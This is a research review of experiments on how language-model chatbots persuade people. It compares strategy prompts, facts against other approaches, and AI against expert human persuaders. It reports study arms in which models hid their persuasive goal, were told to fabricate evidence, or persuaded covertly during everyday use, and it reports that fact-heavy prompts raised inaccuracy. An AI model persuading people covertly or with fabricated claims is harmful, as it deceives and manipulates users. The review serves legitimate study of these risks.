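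The corpus also has few repetitive persuaders to compare. On average, persuaders used a strategy in 5.8 turns per conversation and used 4.4 different strategies. By Qwen's labels, then, about three quarters of those turns introduced a strategy new to the conversation. Labelling errors probably inflate this figure, and repeating the analysis with the labels from Mistral and Phi-4 would show how much the result depends on the choice of labelling model.

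Comparing the more varied half of the conversations with the less varied half would reliably detect a difference in donation rates of about 9 points, but could easily miss a smaller one. The 9-point figure is slightly optimistic because the 1,017 two-person conversations involved only 1,285 people, and the public data don't identify who took part more than once.

### How people resisted a debunking chatbot

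In transcripts of conversations with AI, some people object to the persuader itself, which is another kind of obstacle. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, in three-round conversations that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. According to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by an average of 20% among the 2,190 participants, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

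*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) used the transcripts to examine how participants resisted. The prompt told the chatbot to persuade the user based on the user's own reasoning and to encourage reflection, but it didn't list any strategies. The chatbot still frequently used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that relies on open questions, affirmation, reflective listening and summaries.

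Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows", and another said it took anything written down as the truth. Others distrusted the official sources it cited or said that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. One refused to go on talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Switching from evidence to empathy wouldn't answer any of these complaints.

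Wardle and colleagues use these remarks as illustrations and don't say how common each kind was. Resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory, but people who changed their minds may have had similar doubts about the chatbot. The researchers also worry that an irritating conversation could strengthen a participant's original belief, and an average reduction across all participants would hide this.

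Comparing different versions of the chatbot gives firmer evidence about what makes it persuasive. *Just the facts* tested eight variations on these conversations in a later experiment with 1,297 people. It reports that the effect persisted in most of them, including one in which the chatbot offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

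## Experiments with people: one strategy, all strategies or none

A model that could choose freely among six strategies persuaded people more than a model given no strategy, but less than one told to rely on facts and evidence. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports this result and comes closest to testing a wide list of strategies on people. The facts and evidence prompt, which described only that one strategy, was the most persuasive in the study.

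### Eight prompts assigned at random

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once. In each conversation, the model tried to persuade the person of one of 707 positions without revealing that this was its goal. One position was that the UK should reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

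Participants rated the position on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and most of its members chatted with a model about something else, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the two groups, in percentage points.

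The experiments therefore measured attitudes, which are only a rough guide to what people do. Nobody had to give money, sign a petition or otherwise act on a new opinion. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, which suggests that people weren't only being polite to the chatbot.

The researchers assigned one of eight prompts at random, with equal probability. The table compares seven of them with the eighth, a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The figures are averages over the three experiments.

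| Prompt | What it tells the model to do | Difference from basic prompt (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, evidence and research that the person probably hasn't heard | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Free choice | Mix the other six strategies and switch between them | +1.37 | 0.92 to 1.81 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate, combining many kinds of reason and rebutting objections | +1.26 | 0.81 to 1.71 |
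| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or respected ones | +0.04 | −0.41 to 0.49 |
| Storytelling | Tell a moving story about someone and connect it to the issue | −0.02 | −0.47 to 0.43 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's moral values and present the position as serving them | −0.78 | −1.23 to −0.33 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before offering any arguments | −1.53 | −1.96 to −1.10 |

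None of the prompts told the model to analyse the conversation before replying, so extra reasoning can't explain the differences, though it might in Nozue and colleagues' comparison of persuaders with and without a list.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, the two prompts that did worse than the basic one, both have the model begin by asking about the person's views or values. Participants could leave after two turns, so some may have answered questions without hearing much of an argument. In the DailyPersuasion scenarios, too, the persuader with the long list lost most often when it opened with a question.

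These strategies may still work well for human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their results cover only models' use of the strategies, and that people may find a machine less empathetic than a human. The storytelling prompt also told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, and a chatbot would normally have to invent that person.

### The free-choice prompt

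The researchers call the free-choice prompt "Mega". It describes the other six strategies at length, in nearly the same words as the single-strategy prompts. It tells the model to "mix and match the persuasive strategies you believe are strongest" and to switch between them during the conversation, depending on which is most persuasive. The paper's methods section describes this as permission to use any of the strategies or none, but the prompt's wording is closer to an instruction to use several.

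Nozue and colleagues would call this a list with descriptions, here written as instructions instead of definitions. The six strategies are broad. The debate strategy alone covers 13 kinds of argument, including appeals to history, cost–benefit analysis and metaphor. The experiments didn't include a version that only named the strategies, so they can't show whether explaining the strategies helps.

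Models moved opinions by 8.34 points with the basic prompt. The free-choice prompt added 1.37 points, an improvement of about 16%. With the information prompt, models moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than with the basic prompt. The first experiment included two separate conversations, so there are four sets of results.

| Conversations | Models | Free choice vs basic (pp) | Information vs basic (pp) |
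|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | 13 models | +1.29 | +1.41 |
| First experiment, second conversation | GPT-4o | +0.86 | +2.65 |
| Second experiment | Five models | +1.73 | +2.05 |
| Third experiment | Four models | +1.87 | +2.81 |

Free choice beat the basic prompt every time. The information prompt beat free choice by an average of 0.92 points, and the published averages and standard errors imply an interval of about 0.5 to 1.4. This lead is clear overall, but the two prompts were almost level in two of the four sets. The models differ between sets, and later work, including *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that the best strategy can depend on the model.

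Whether giving the model all six strategies helps depends on whether the operator knows which one works best. The six single-strategy prompts beat the basic prompt by only 0.21 points on average, so an operator choosing at random would gain more than a point by using all six instead. But using all six would lose almost a point compared with using only the information strategy, which worked best.

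The shortfall is puzzling because a model with free choice could have used only information. In the third experiment, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while models with the information prompt made about 22. It may have failed to identify the strongest strategy, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the failed donation dialogue about giving $1. Or it may have identified the strongest strategy but switched to others anyway because it was instructed to. Testing a prompt that described the same six strategies, with an instruction to use only the best one, would help separate these explanations.

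### Permission to vary and variety in use

Hackenburg and colleagues randomised whether a model was allowed to vary its strategy, not how much it varied. A model with free choice might use one strategy for the whole conversation, and a model with the basic prompt might use five. The 1.37-point effect is therefore the effect of the whole prompt, including whatever the model learned about persuasion from its long descriptions.

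The researchers checked whether models followed their prompts by having GPT-4o score 1,000 conversations from 0 to 100 for the presence of each strategy. On average, the strategy that the prompt called for scored highest. The researchers advise caution about these scores because no human rater checked them and one model was judging others. A high score for "mix and match" also wouldn't show how many strategies a model used or how evenly it used them.

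The paper reports no entropy or similar measure for the free-choice conversations. The raw conversations aren't public, for privacy reasons, so other researchers can't easily calculate one.

The debate prompt provides a little more evidence. Although it counts as one strategy, it tells the model to combine several kinds of reason and emphasise their diversity. So the two prompts that most explicitly ask for variety came second and third, with almost the same effect, as one would expect if variety helped somewhat. But both prompts also led models to state many more facts than the basic prompt did.

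A direct test would give every persuader the same two strategies and randomly assign each persuader to use only one or alternate between them. The effect is likely to be small. Judging by how much opinions varied in these experiments, reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 4,000 people in each group.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt worked best because it made models state more facts. They call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. GPT-4o counted the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

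Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77. Because there were only eight prompts, its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. The preprint gave a correlation of 0.76, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.99.

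The researchers used machine learning to find the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effect, based on their combination of model, prompt, training and personal information. In these, the models made 22.5 claims and moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points in the average condition. At the slope of 0.30 points per claim, the extra 16.9 claims could explain 5.1 points of the 6.5-point difference.

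That calculation treats an association as an effect. The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, and the information prompt also instructs the model to cite studies, correct misconceptions, explain abstract ideas with analogies and avoid emotional appeals. Any of these could persuade people even if the number of claims stayed the same.

Participants' impressions fit the same account. Across prompts, how strongly they agreed that they had "learned a lot" correlated with persuasion at 0.90. But they answered after giving their final opinion, and people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to think they learned something.

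The number of claims doesn't explain all the results. In the third experiment, models with the norms prompt or free choice made about 12 claims per conversation, while those with the basic prompt made about four. Yet the norms prompt did 0.9 points worse than the basic prompt, and free choice did 1.9 points better. Hearing how many people support a policy may matter less than learning what the policy would do.

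The other exception is a training method from the second experiment. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. For two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points, about as much as the information prompt did. But it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 points of that increase.

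All 12 drafts came from the same prompt, so this gain came from choosing a better reply for the moment rather than from a longer list of strategies. Choosing replies to suit the moment also seems to have helped most in the donation study by Shi and colleagues. The gain was much smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, which leaves less to choose between.

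Free choice did slightly better than predicted from its claims in all four sets of conversations. The gaps, calculated by applying the researchers' fitted line to their published averages, range from 0.2 to 1.2 points. Variety might be one reason, but gaps of this size clearly have other causes too, because in the third experiment the basic prompt, which suggests no strategy, beat its prediction by 1.7 points.

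Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models fully trained by their developers, it explained 75%. The pattern may extend to people, since claim density also predicted which human persuaders did better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

Removing facts is a better test of whether they matter, and it greatly weakened the debunking chatbot in *Just the facts*. Telling the chatbot to keep its replies short did not greatly weaken it, although the replies were roughly half as long and presumably made fewer claims. This suggests that a few relevant facts may produce most of the effect. However, only 137 people received the short replies, and the researchers chose their sample sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

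In the same study, a single message written for the individual reduced conspiracy beliefs about as well as a full dialogue. A single message can't change approach when the person objects, so this result casts some doubt on the value of switching strategies mid-conversation. For politics, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Because the message was short, the conversation's advantage could come from room for more facts as well as from responding to the person.

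Current models may make more factual claims per message than those in the 2025 study. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used a newer model with the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same positions. It made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, although nobody compared old and new models side by side.

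### The cost in accuracy

The information prompt also made models less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims with a score above 50 as accurate. On the sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. The table shows results from the third experiment, with the average for the other seven prompts first and the information prompt second.

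| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate. The number of true claims still rose, because the models made many more claims overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, true claims rose from roughly 7 to 17 per conversation, and false claims rose from 2 to more than 10. We can't tell from these totals whether the true claims or the false ones changed people's minds.

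With the information prompt, Grok-3 made more claims than any other model, and more than half of its claims were inaccurate. It still persuaded people less than GPT-4.5, which made about 13 fewer claims per conversation.

To test directly whether false claims persuade, the researchers told a Llama model in the second experiment to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It moved opinions 0.73 points less than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

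A comparison of all the conditions in the third experiment supports the same conclusion. Each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only about 0.01 points more. This is also an association, but it suggests that the errors are more likely a by-product of producing many facts quickly than the cause of the persuasion.

Participants were still exposed to the errors. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition, or roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

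### Knowing the person

A persuader that knows something about its listener should be able to choose a more suitable strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. In the first experiment, they put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this kind of information, along with details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they gave the same kind of information to the model that picked the best draft reply.

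On average, these methods added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64. This was less than a fifth of what the information prompt added. No single method added as much as one point.

The researchers conclude that people differ only a little in how they respond to different messages. This weakens the main argument for having many strategies, which is that different people need different ones. If that were true of most people, a model that knew their politics and their reasons should have been much more persuasive when it chose a strategy to suit them.

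The comparison measures only what personal information adds, because a model without it can still adapt to what the person writes. The models may also have used that information poorly, in which case a better persuader would gain more from it.

Even so, these results contrast sharply with those from simulated listeners, where the planner that Zhang and colleagues trained against varied personas did far better than an untrained persuader. The comparison is imperfect, because political opinions differ from donations and the planner's advantage had several sources. But personas may make simulated listeners unusually predictable, which would exaggerate the benefit of matching the strategy to the listener.

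## Experiments with people: whether the best strategy depends on the model

Telling a model to lead with facts and evidence, the strategy that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, made newer Claude and Grok models more persuasive but newer GPT models less persuasive. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le report this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which describes two experiments from 2025 with 19,145 participants. If the result holds, an operator can't assume that the best strategy for one model will be the best for another.

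### One prompt, seven models

The experiments covered two American issues: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Some participants talked with a chatbot for up to 500 seconds, and others watched an unrelated video. In August, the chatbots argued against the wage increase and in favour of the tuition policy. In November, they argued against whichever view the participant had given beforehand.

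The chatbots persuaded more people than campaign advertisements did. Compared with the unrelated video, a conversation raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, and a 43-second advertisement raised it by 13.5. The minimum-wage advertisement failed to load, so Chen and colleagues adjusted an estimate from their earlier study, which gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so their advantage may come partly from having more time to make a case.

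Half of the chatbots received a plain request to persuade, and the other half received the information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues used. The table shows how far each model moved opinions on a five-point scale. The last column shows how the information prompt changed the effect on the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference | Difference in share persuaded (pp) |
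|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.09 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 0.48 | 0.60 | +0.12 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 0.59 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 0.47 | 0.50 | +0.03 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.14 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 0.48 | 0.54 | +0.06 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 0.68 | 0.44 | −0.24 | −9.4 |
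| Grok 4 (November) | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.17 | +3.3 |

The loss for GPT is the most reliable of these differences. It appeared in both experiments and, on the five-point scale, for every combination of issue and side. The gains are less certain. Grok 4's gain was 0.03 in one experiment and 0.17 in the other, so differences of that size between models are weak evidence that the models differ.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt has no overall advantage, but if GPT is left out, their results are close to the 2.3-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found on a scale from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues' five-point scale has four steps, so a shift of 0.1 is equivalent to 2.5 points out of 100. After this conversion, the information prompt's average gain for the other three models was 2.0 points in August and 3.1 in November.

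The two studies' results therefore differ mostly for GPT models. In the earlier experiments, the information prompt made both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive. Newer GPT models may respond to it differently, but the two studies also compared it with different things.

In the newer study, only the plain prompt called for concise replies in plain text. The information prompt also gave the model the role of a canvasser and instructions to hide its goal. Any of these differences could have hurt GPT. GPT-5 already wrote much more than the other models in November, with a median of 1,096 words per conversation compared with 562 to 769, and the people talking to it wrote the least. The published word counts don't separate the two prompts, so they can't show whether the information prompt made GPT-5's replies too long.

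The effect of the prompt also depended on the issue. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the information prompt added about 0.25 on the minimum wage, whichever side the model argued, but less than 0.05 on tuition. This may be because there are more useful statistics about wages.

Even the ranking of the models changed with the side they argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at arguing for the tuition policy, moving opponents by 0.96 compared with 0.65 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the best at arguing against it, moving supporters by 0.37 compared with 0.21 for Claude. Each participant heard the case against their own view, so part of this reversal could come from differences between the two groups of listeners.

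### Strategies found in the transcripts

Chen and colleagues had a model read conversations and propose a list of persuasion strategies, whereas most studies start with a list and look for those strategies in the text. They gave GPT-5 mini ten conversations from each of two conditions, such as GPT-5 with the plain prompt and GPT-5 with the information prompt, and asked what might explain the difference in persuasion. They repeated this with new batches and with five pairs of conditions, kept the explanations that recurred, and merged similar ones, which left ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated how strongly each strategy featured in the 4,790 conversations from November, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central).

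This method can find strategies that nobody thought to list, such as suggesting a compromise policy. But the researchers told GPT-5 mini how persuasive each condition had been, and a model given the result can produce a plausible explanation for it from almost any text. The ratings also vary in quality. On a sample of 100 conversations, a human rater's scores correlated with the model's at 0.91 for calls to action but only 0.11 for hedging.

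The table shows seven of the ten strategies. The second column gives the change in attitude, on the five-point scale, associated with a one-point higher rating for the same model and prompt. The other columns show how the average rating changed from the plain prompt to the information prompt.

| Strategy | Associated change in attitude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action outside the chat | +0.41 | 1.3 → 1.1 | 1.8 → 1.2 |
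| Joint problem-solving | +0.22 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 3.2 |
| Rapport and affirmation | +0.16 | 3.4 → 3.2 | 3.3 → 2.7 |
| Questions about the person | +0.13 | 3.8 → 3.5 | 4.0 → 2.8 |
| Named sources and numbers | +0.02 | 2.3 → 4.6 | 1.8 → 4.8 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.19 | 2.3 → 2.6 | 3.1 → 3.6 |
| Arguing against the person | −0.37 | 3.6 → 3.1 | 3.1 → 2.6 |

The information prompt changed both models in much the same way, although it helped Claude and hurt GPT-5. Both cited far more sources, hedged more and argued less. They differed most clearly in warmth and in questions about the person. GPT-5 showed less warmth and asked many fewer questions, while Claude changed little. Perhaps Claude added evidence to its usual manner and GPT-5 gave up a manner that was working, but this is a guess based on only two models.

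Chen and colleagues suggest that calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative, helped make GPT-5 so persuasive with the plain prompt. GPT-5's rating for calls to action fell by 0.61 with the information prompt, and 0.61 × 0.41 is 0.25. Taken at face value, that drop would explain about all of GPT-5's loss, an almost suspiciously close fit.

However, the person's response may determine which strategy the chatbot uses, as with guilt and reciprocity in the recorded donation conversations. In one published example, the chatbot tells the participant to contact their representatives only after saying it is glad that the two are on the same page. A chatbot also argues more with people who keep objecting. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem, and the two strategies with the largest associations are the most exposed to it.

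The ratings also allow a rough test of whether using more strategies at once makes a model more persuasive, and they give no sign that it does. GPT-5 had the highest average ratings of any model across all ten strategies, 3.2 with the plain prompt and 3.1 with the information prompt. Yet of the eight combinations of model and prompt, GPT-5 persuaded the most with the plain prompt and the second least with the information prompt. Gemini 3 with the plain prompt had the lowest average, 2.2, and came sixth in persuasion. Across the eight combinations, the correlation between average rating and persuasion is about 0.2, which is negligible with so few cases. The average is only an approximate measure of breadth because it counts hedging and arguing as strategies.

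### Elections in three countries

Preventing a persuader from using facts tests their contribution more directly than counting them does. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran such a test before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Their chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in short conversations with participants, who rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and afterwards.

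The standard prompt instructed the model to be respectful and fact-based, to use arguments, analogies and metaphors, and to answer the person's concerns. It also included the person's own views and the issue they cared about most. Each variant left out part of this prompt. The table shows the gap in final preference between people who talked with chatbots supporting opposite candidates, and how much each variant changed that gap.

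| Country | What the variant removed | Gap with standard prompt (points) | Change in gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Facts and reasoned argument | 10.0 | −5.9 | −9.3 to −2.5 |
| Poland | Facts and reasoned argument | 9.9 | −7.7 | −11.8 to −3.7 |
| Poland | Tailoring to the person | 9.9 | −1.6 | −6.0 to 2.9 |
| Poland | Advice on how to persuade | 9.9 | −1.8 | −6.3 to 2.7 |

Without facts, the chatbots lost more than half of their effect in Canada and more than three quarters of it in Poland. In Poland, the chatbot supporting Karol Nawrocki even moved his supporters 3.3 points towards the other candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski.

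The variant's prompt banned counterevidence, critical thinking and any strategy based on reason, as well as facts. Under these restrictions, one Canadian chatbot compared the economy to a ship in a storm, with Mark Carney as the captain, and then to a garden, with Carney as the gardener. Chen and colleagues argue that such a restriction could make a model worse at conversation generally, which would make facts seem more important than they are.

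Lin and colleagues checked what the models did under each prompt by having GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 code the conversations for 27 strategies. Some of these were suggested by OpenAI's o1 model, and others came from research on campaign messages. The chatbots without facts also less often asked questions that prompt reflection or answered objections before the person raised them. The loss of persuasion therefore can't be attributed to the missing facts alone.

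Without the advice on how to persuade, the models used much the same strategies, apart from less storytelling, and were about as persuasive. The interval for the Polish result is wide, though, and doesn't rule out a loss of half the effect. Descriptions mattered more to the persuader's choices in the tests by Nozue and colleagues, where the model had to pick a strategy at every turn. General advice may matter less because a capable model already follows most of it.

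The published coding shows how the prompts changed the use of strategies, but not which strategies went with larger effects. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee summarised an earlier, American version as finding that politeness, fact-based arguments and personalised replies were associated with more persuasion. The referee objected that this was only a correlation and asked for experiments that assigned strategies at random. The Canadian and Polish experiments partly meet that request, and they support the finding about facts much better than the one about personalised replies.

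Lin and colleagues left one strategy, direct replies to objections, out of their coding because a chatbot can use it only if the person objects, and people who object are probably harder to persuade. The same problem affects calls to action and arguing.

The American experiments show how much the topic matters. Among 2,306 people choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the final gap between the two groups was only 2.9 points. In Massachusetts, the same team had chatbots argue for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and the gap was 22.7 points among the 193 participants without extreme views on it. Most voters had heard a great deal about both presidential candidates and probably much less about psychedelics.

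Strategies are also harder to compare on a topic where persuasion has such a small effect. If one prompt's effect is 20% larger than another's, the difference is about half a point in the presidential experiment and 4.5 points in the psychedelics one. An experiment on a presidential race could easily miss a difference between two strategies that is clear on other topics.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote, which is closer to willingness to act than a preference is. In Poland, removing the prompt's advice on how to persuade had opposite effects on the two candidates' supporters. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, hearing from a chatbot on their own side raised the likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with hearing from one on the other side, and removing the advice eliminated this gain. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the standard prompt had no clear effect,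 and removing the advice improved the effect by 5.8 points. At least half of each group had already put their likelihood at 100%, so these results depend on the minority who could still move up and are a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

### Tailored messages and conversations

The weak effect of tailoring in Poland agrees with an earlier test. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on how far teachers should bring politics into the classroom (1,819). They compared four kinds of persuasion:

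- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order, with tailoring and active thought each adding to it. Instead, the first three had about the same effect, generally between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on the issue of immigration.

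The prompt for the arguing conversation gave GPT-4 a series of tactics from persuasion research, along with the person's background, and six turns in which to use them. Although this resembled a strategy list, the conversation didn't clearly beat one generic message. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tactics, because the conversation and the message also differed in length and format.

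Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the arguments differed between conditions. They had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, then compared the meanings of the summaries. The arguments overlapped strongly across the four conditions, though the full texts clearly differed in style. So presenting much the same case in different ways made little difference to how many people accepted it.

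The motivational interview differed in one important way, because its prompt told the model not to introduce new arguments. The deep-canvassing prompt, which did worst for Hackenburg and colleagues, also made the model listen before arguing, and the Canadian and Polish chatbots without facts had little material for arguments. All three did worse than prompts that let the model make its case. These results support giving people reasons more than they support any particular style of delivery.

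Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, which is compatible with the 41% advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. If a message moves people by 3 points, 41% more is about 1.2 points, and Argyle and colleagues estimated that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. They would probably also have missed the 1.4-point gain from letting a model choose freely among six strategies. Their result rules out the large benefits that some theories predict, but not small ones.

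### Which disagreements are real

Some of the apparent disagreement about models also comes from sample size. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT, DeepSeek and Llama in Canada, or between GPT and DeepSeek in Poland, while Chen and colleagues found Claude more persuasive than Grok. But the Canadian and Polish comparisons have wide intervals, so Lin and colleagues could easily have missed differences like the one between Claude and Grok. In Poland, for example, DeepSeek's gap between opposing chatbots could have been anywhere from 2.5 points smaller than GPT's to 10 points larger.

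The studies also differed in what they told participants about the persuader. Nature Asia (2025) notes that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had their models hide that goal. Knowing that the persuader is an AI may not matter much. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no evidence that a debunking chatbot became less persuasive when the researchers described it as an expert, implying a human one, or made it sound more human. Suspicion of the AI's motives may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. That study let ChatGPT choose whatever arguments, tone and style would persuade best, so this freedom evidently didn't cancel out the distrust.

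The conflicting findings on facts are harder to judge. Removing facts greatly weakened the chatbots in Canada and Poland, yet Chen and colleagues found almost no link between citing sources and changing minds. But their rating is narrower than a measure of factual content, since a reply that gives a figure without a source scores only 3 out of 5, the same as one that merely says "studies show". GPT-5 also averaged 4.8 with the information prompt, which leaves hardly any variation to compare. Both findings could be right if people need some facts to change their minds but extra citations have little further effect.

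This would also limit what we can infer from the link between persuasion and information density. GPT-5 became less persuasive while citing far more evidence, so more evidence can't be enough by itself to make a model more persuasive, at least for GPT-5.

The different results for GPT may therefore be a real disagreement, and the existing experiments can't explain it. A new experiment could give GPT-5 two prompts that differ only in the instruction to lead with facts, with the same length limit and the same rule about revealing its goal. If GPT-5 still did worse with facts, the strategy itself would be a poor fit for the model. If it didn't, the cause would be something else in the original prompts, such as the request for short replies.

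## Real donations and weeks of everyday use

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI told to use a single strategy raised about three times as much in real donations to charity as professional fundraisers did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use barely changed its users' political views. Neither experiment varied the number of strategies, so neither tests the effect of variety directly, but they give a sense of how much technique matters compared with the amount of information a persuader supplies and the chance to be heard.

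### AI against debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In total, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations. Most talked with an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy questions. The debaters chose the questions by voting for those they expected to argue best. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the facts and evidence prompt that had worked best in the 2025 political experiments. They moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100, more than any group of people did.

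| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over all three experiments.

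The tournament winners came from the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They had about eight hours of paid research time, a bonus for each conversation and a chance at a £1,000 prize. None of the 275 lay people and debaters matched the AI's average.

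In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of prompts, because the persuaders chose and described their own strategies. But it gives no sign that relying on facts rather than other strategies helps people the way it helped models in the 2025 experiments.

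### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations from real people rather than simulated persuadees. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each persuadee could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity and keep the rest.

| | AI | Canvassers |
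|---|---|---|
| Persuadees | 1,528 | 1,019 |
| Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 21.3p | 6.6p |
| 95% interval | 16.6p to 26.0p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Extra donations in total | about £325 | about £67 |

Each total is the extra donation per person multiplied by the number of people. The gap of 14.7p per person is well established, with an interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The threefold ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half of the AI's.

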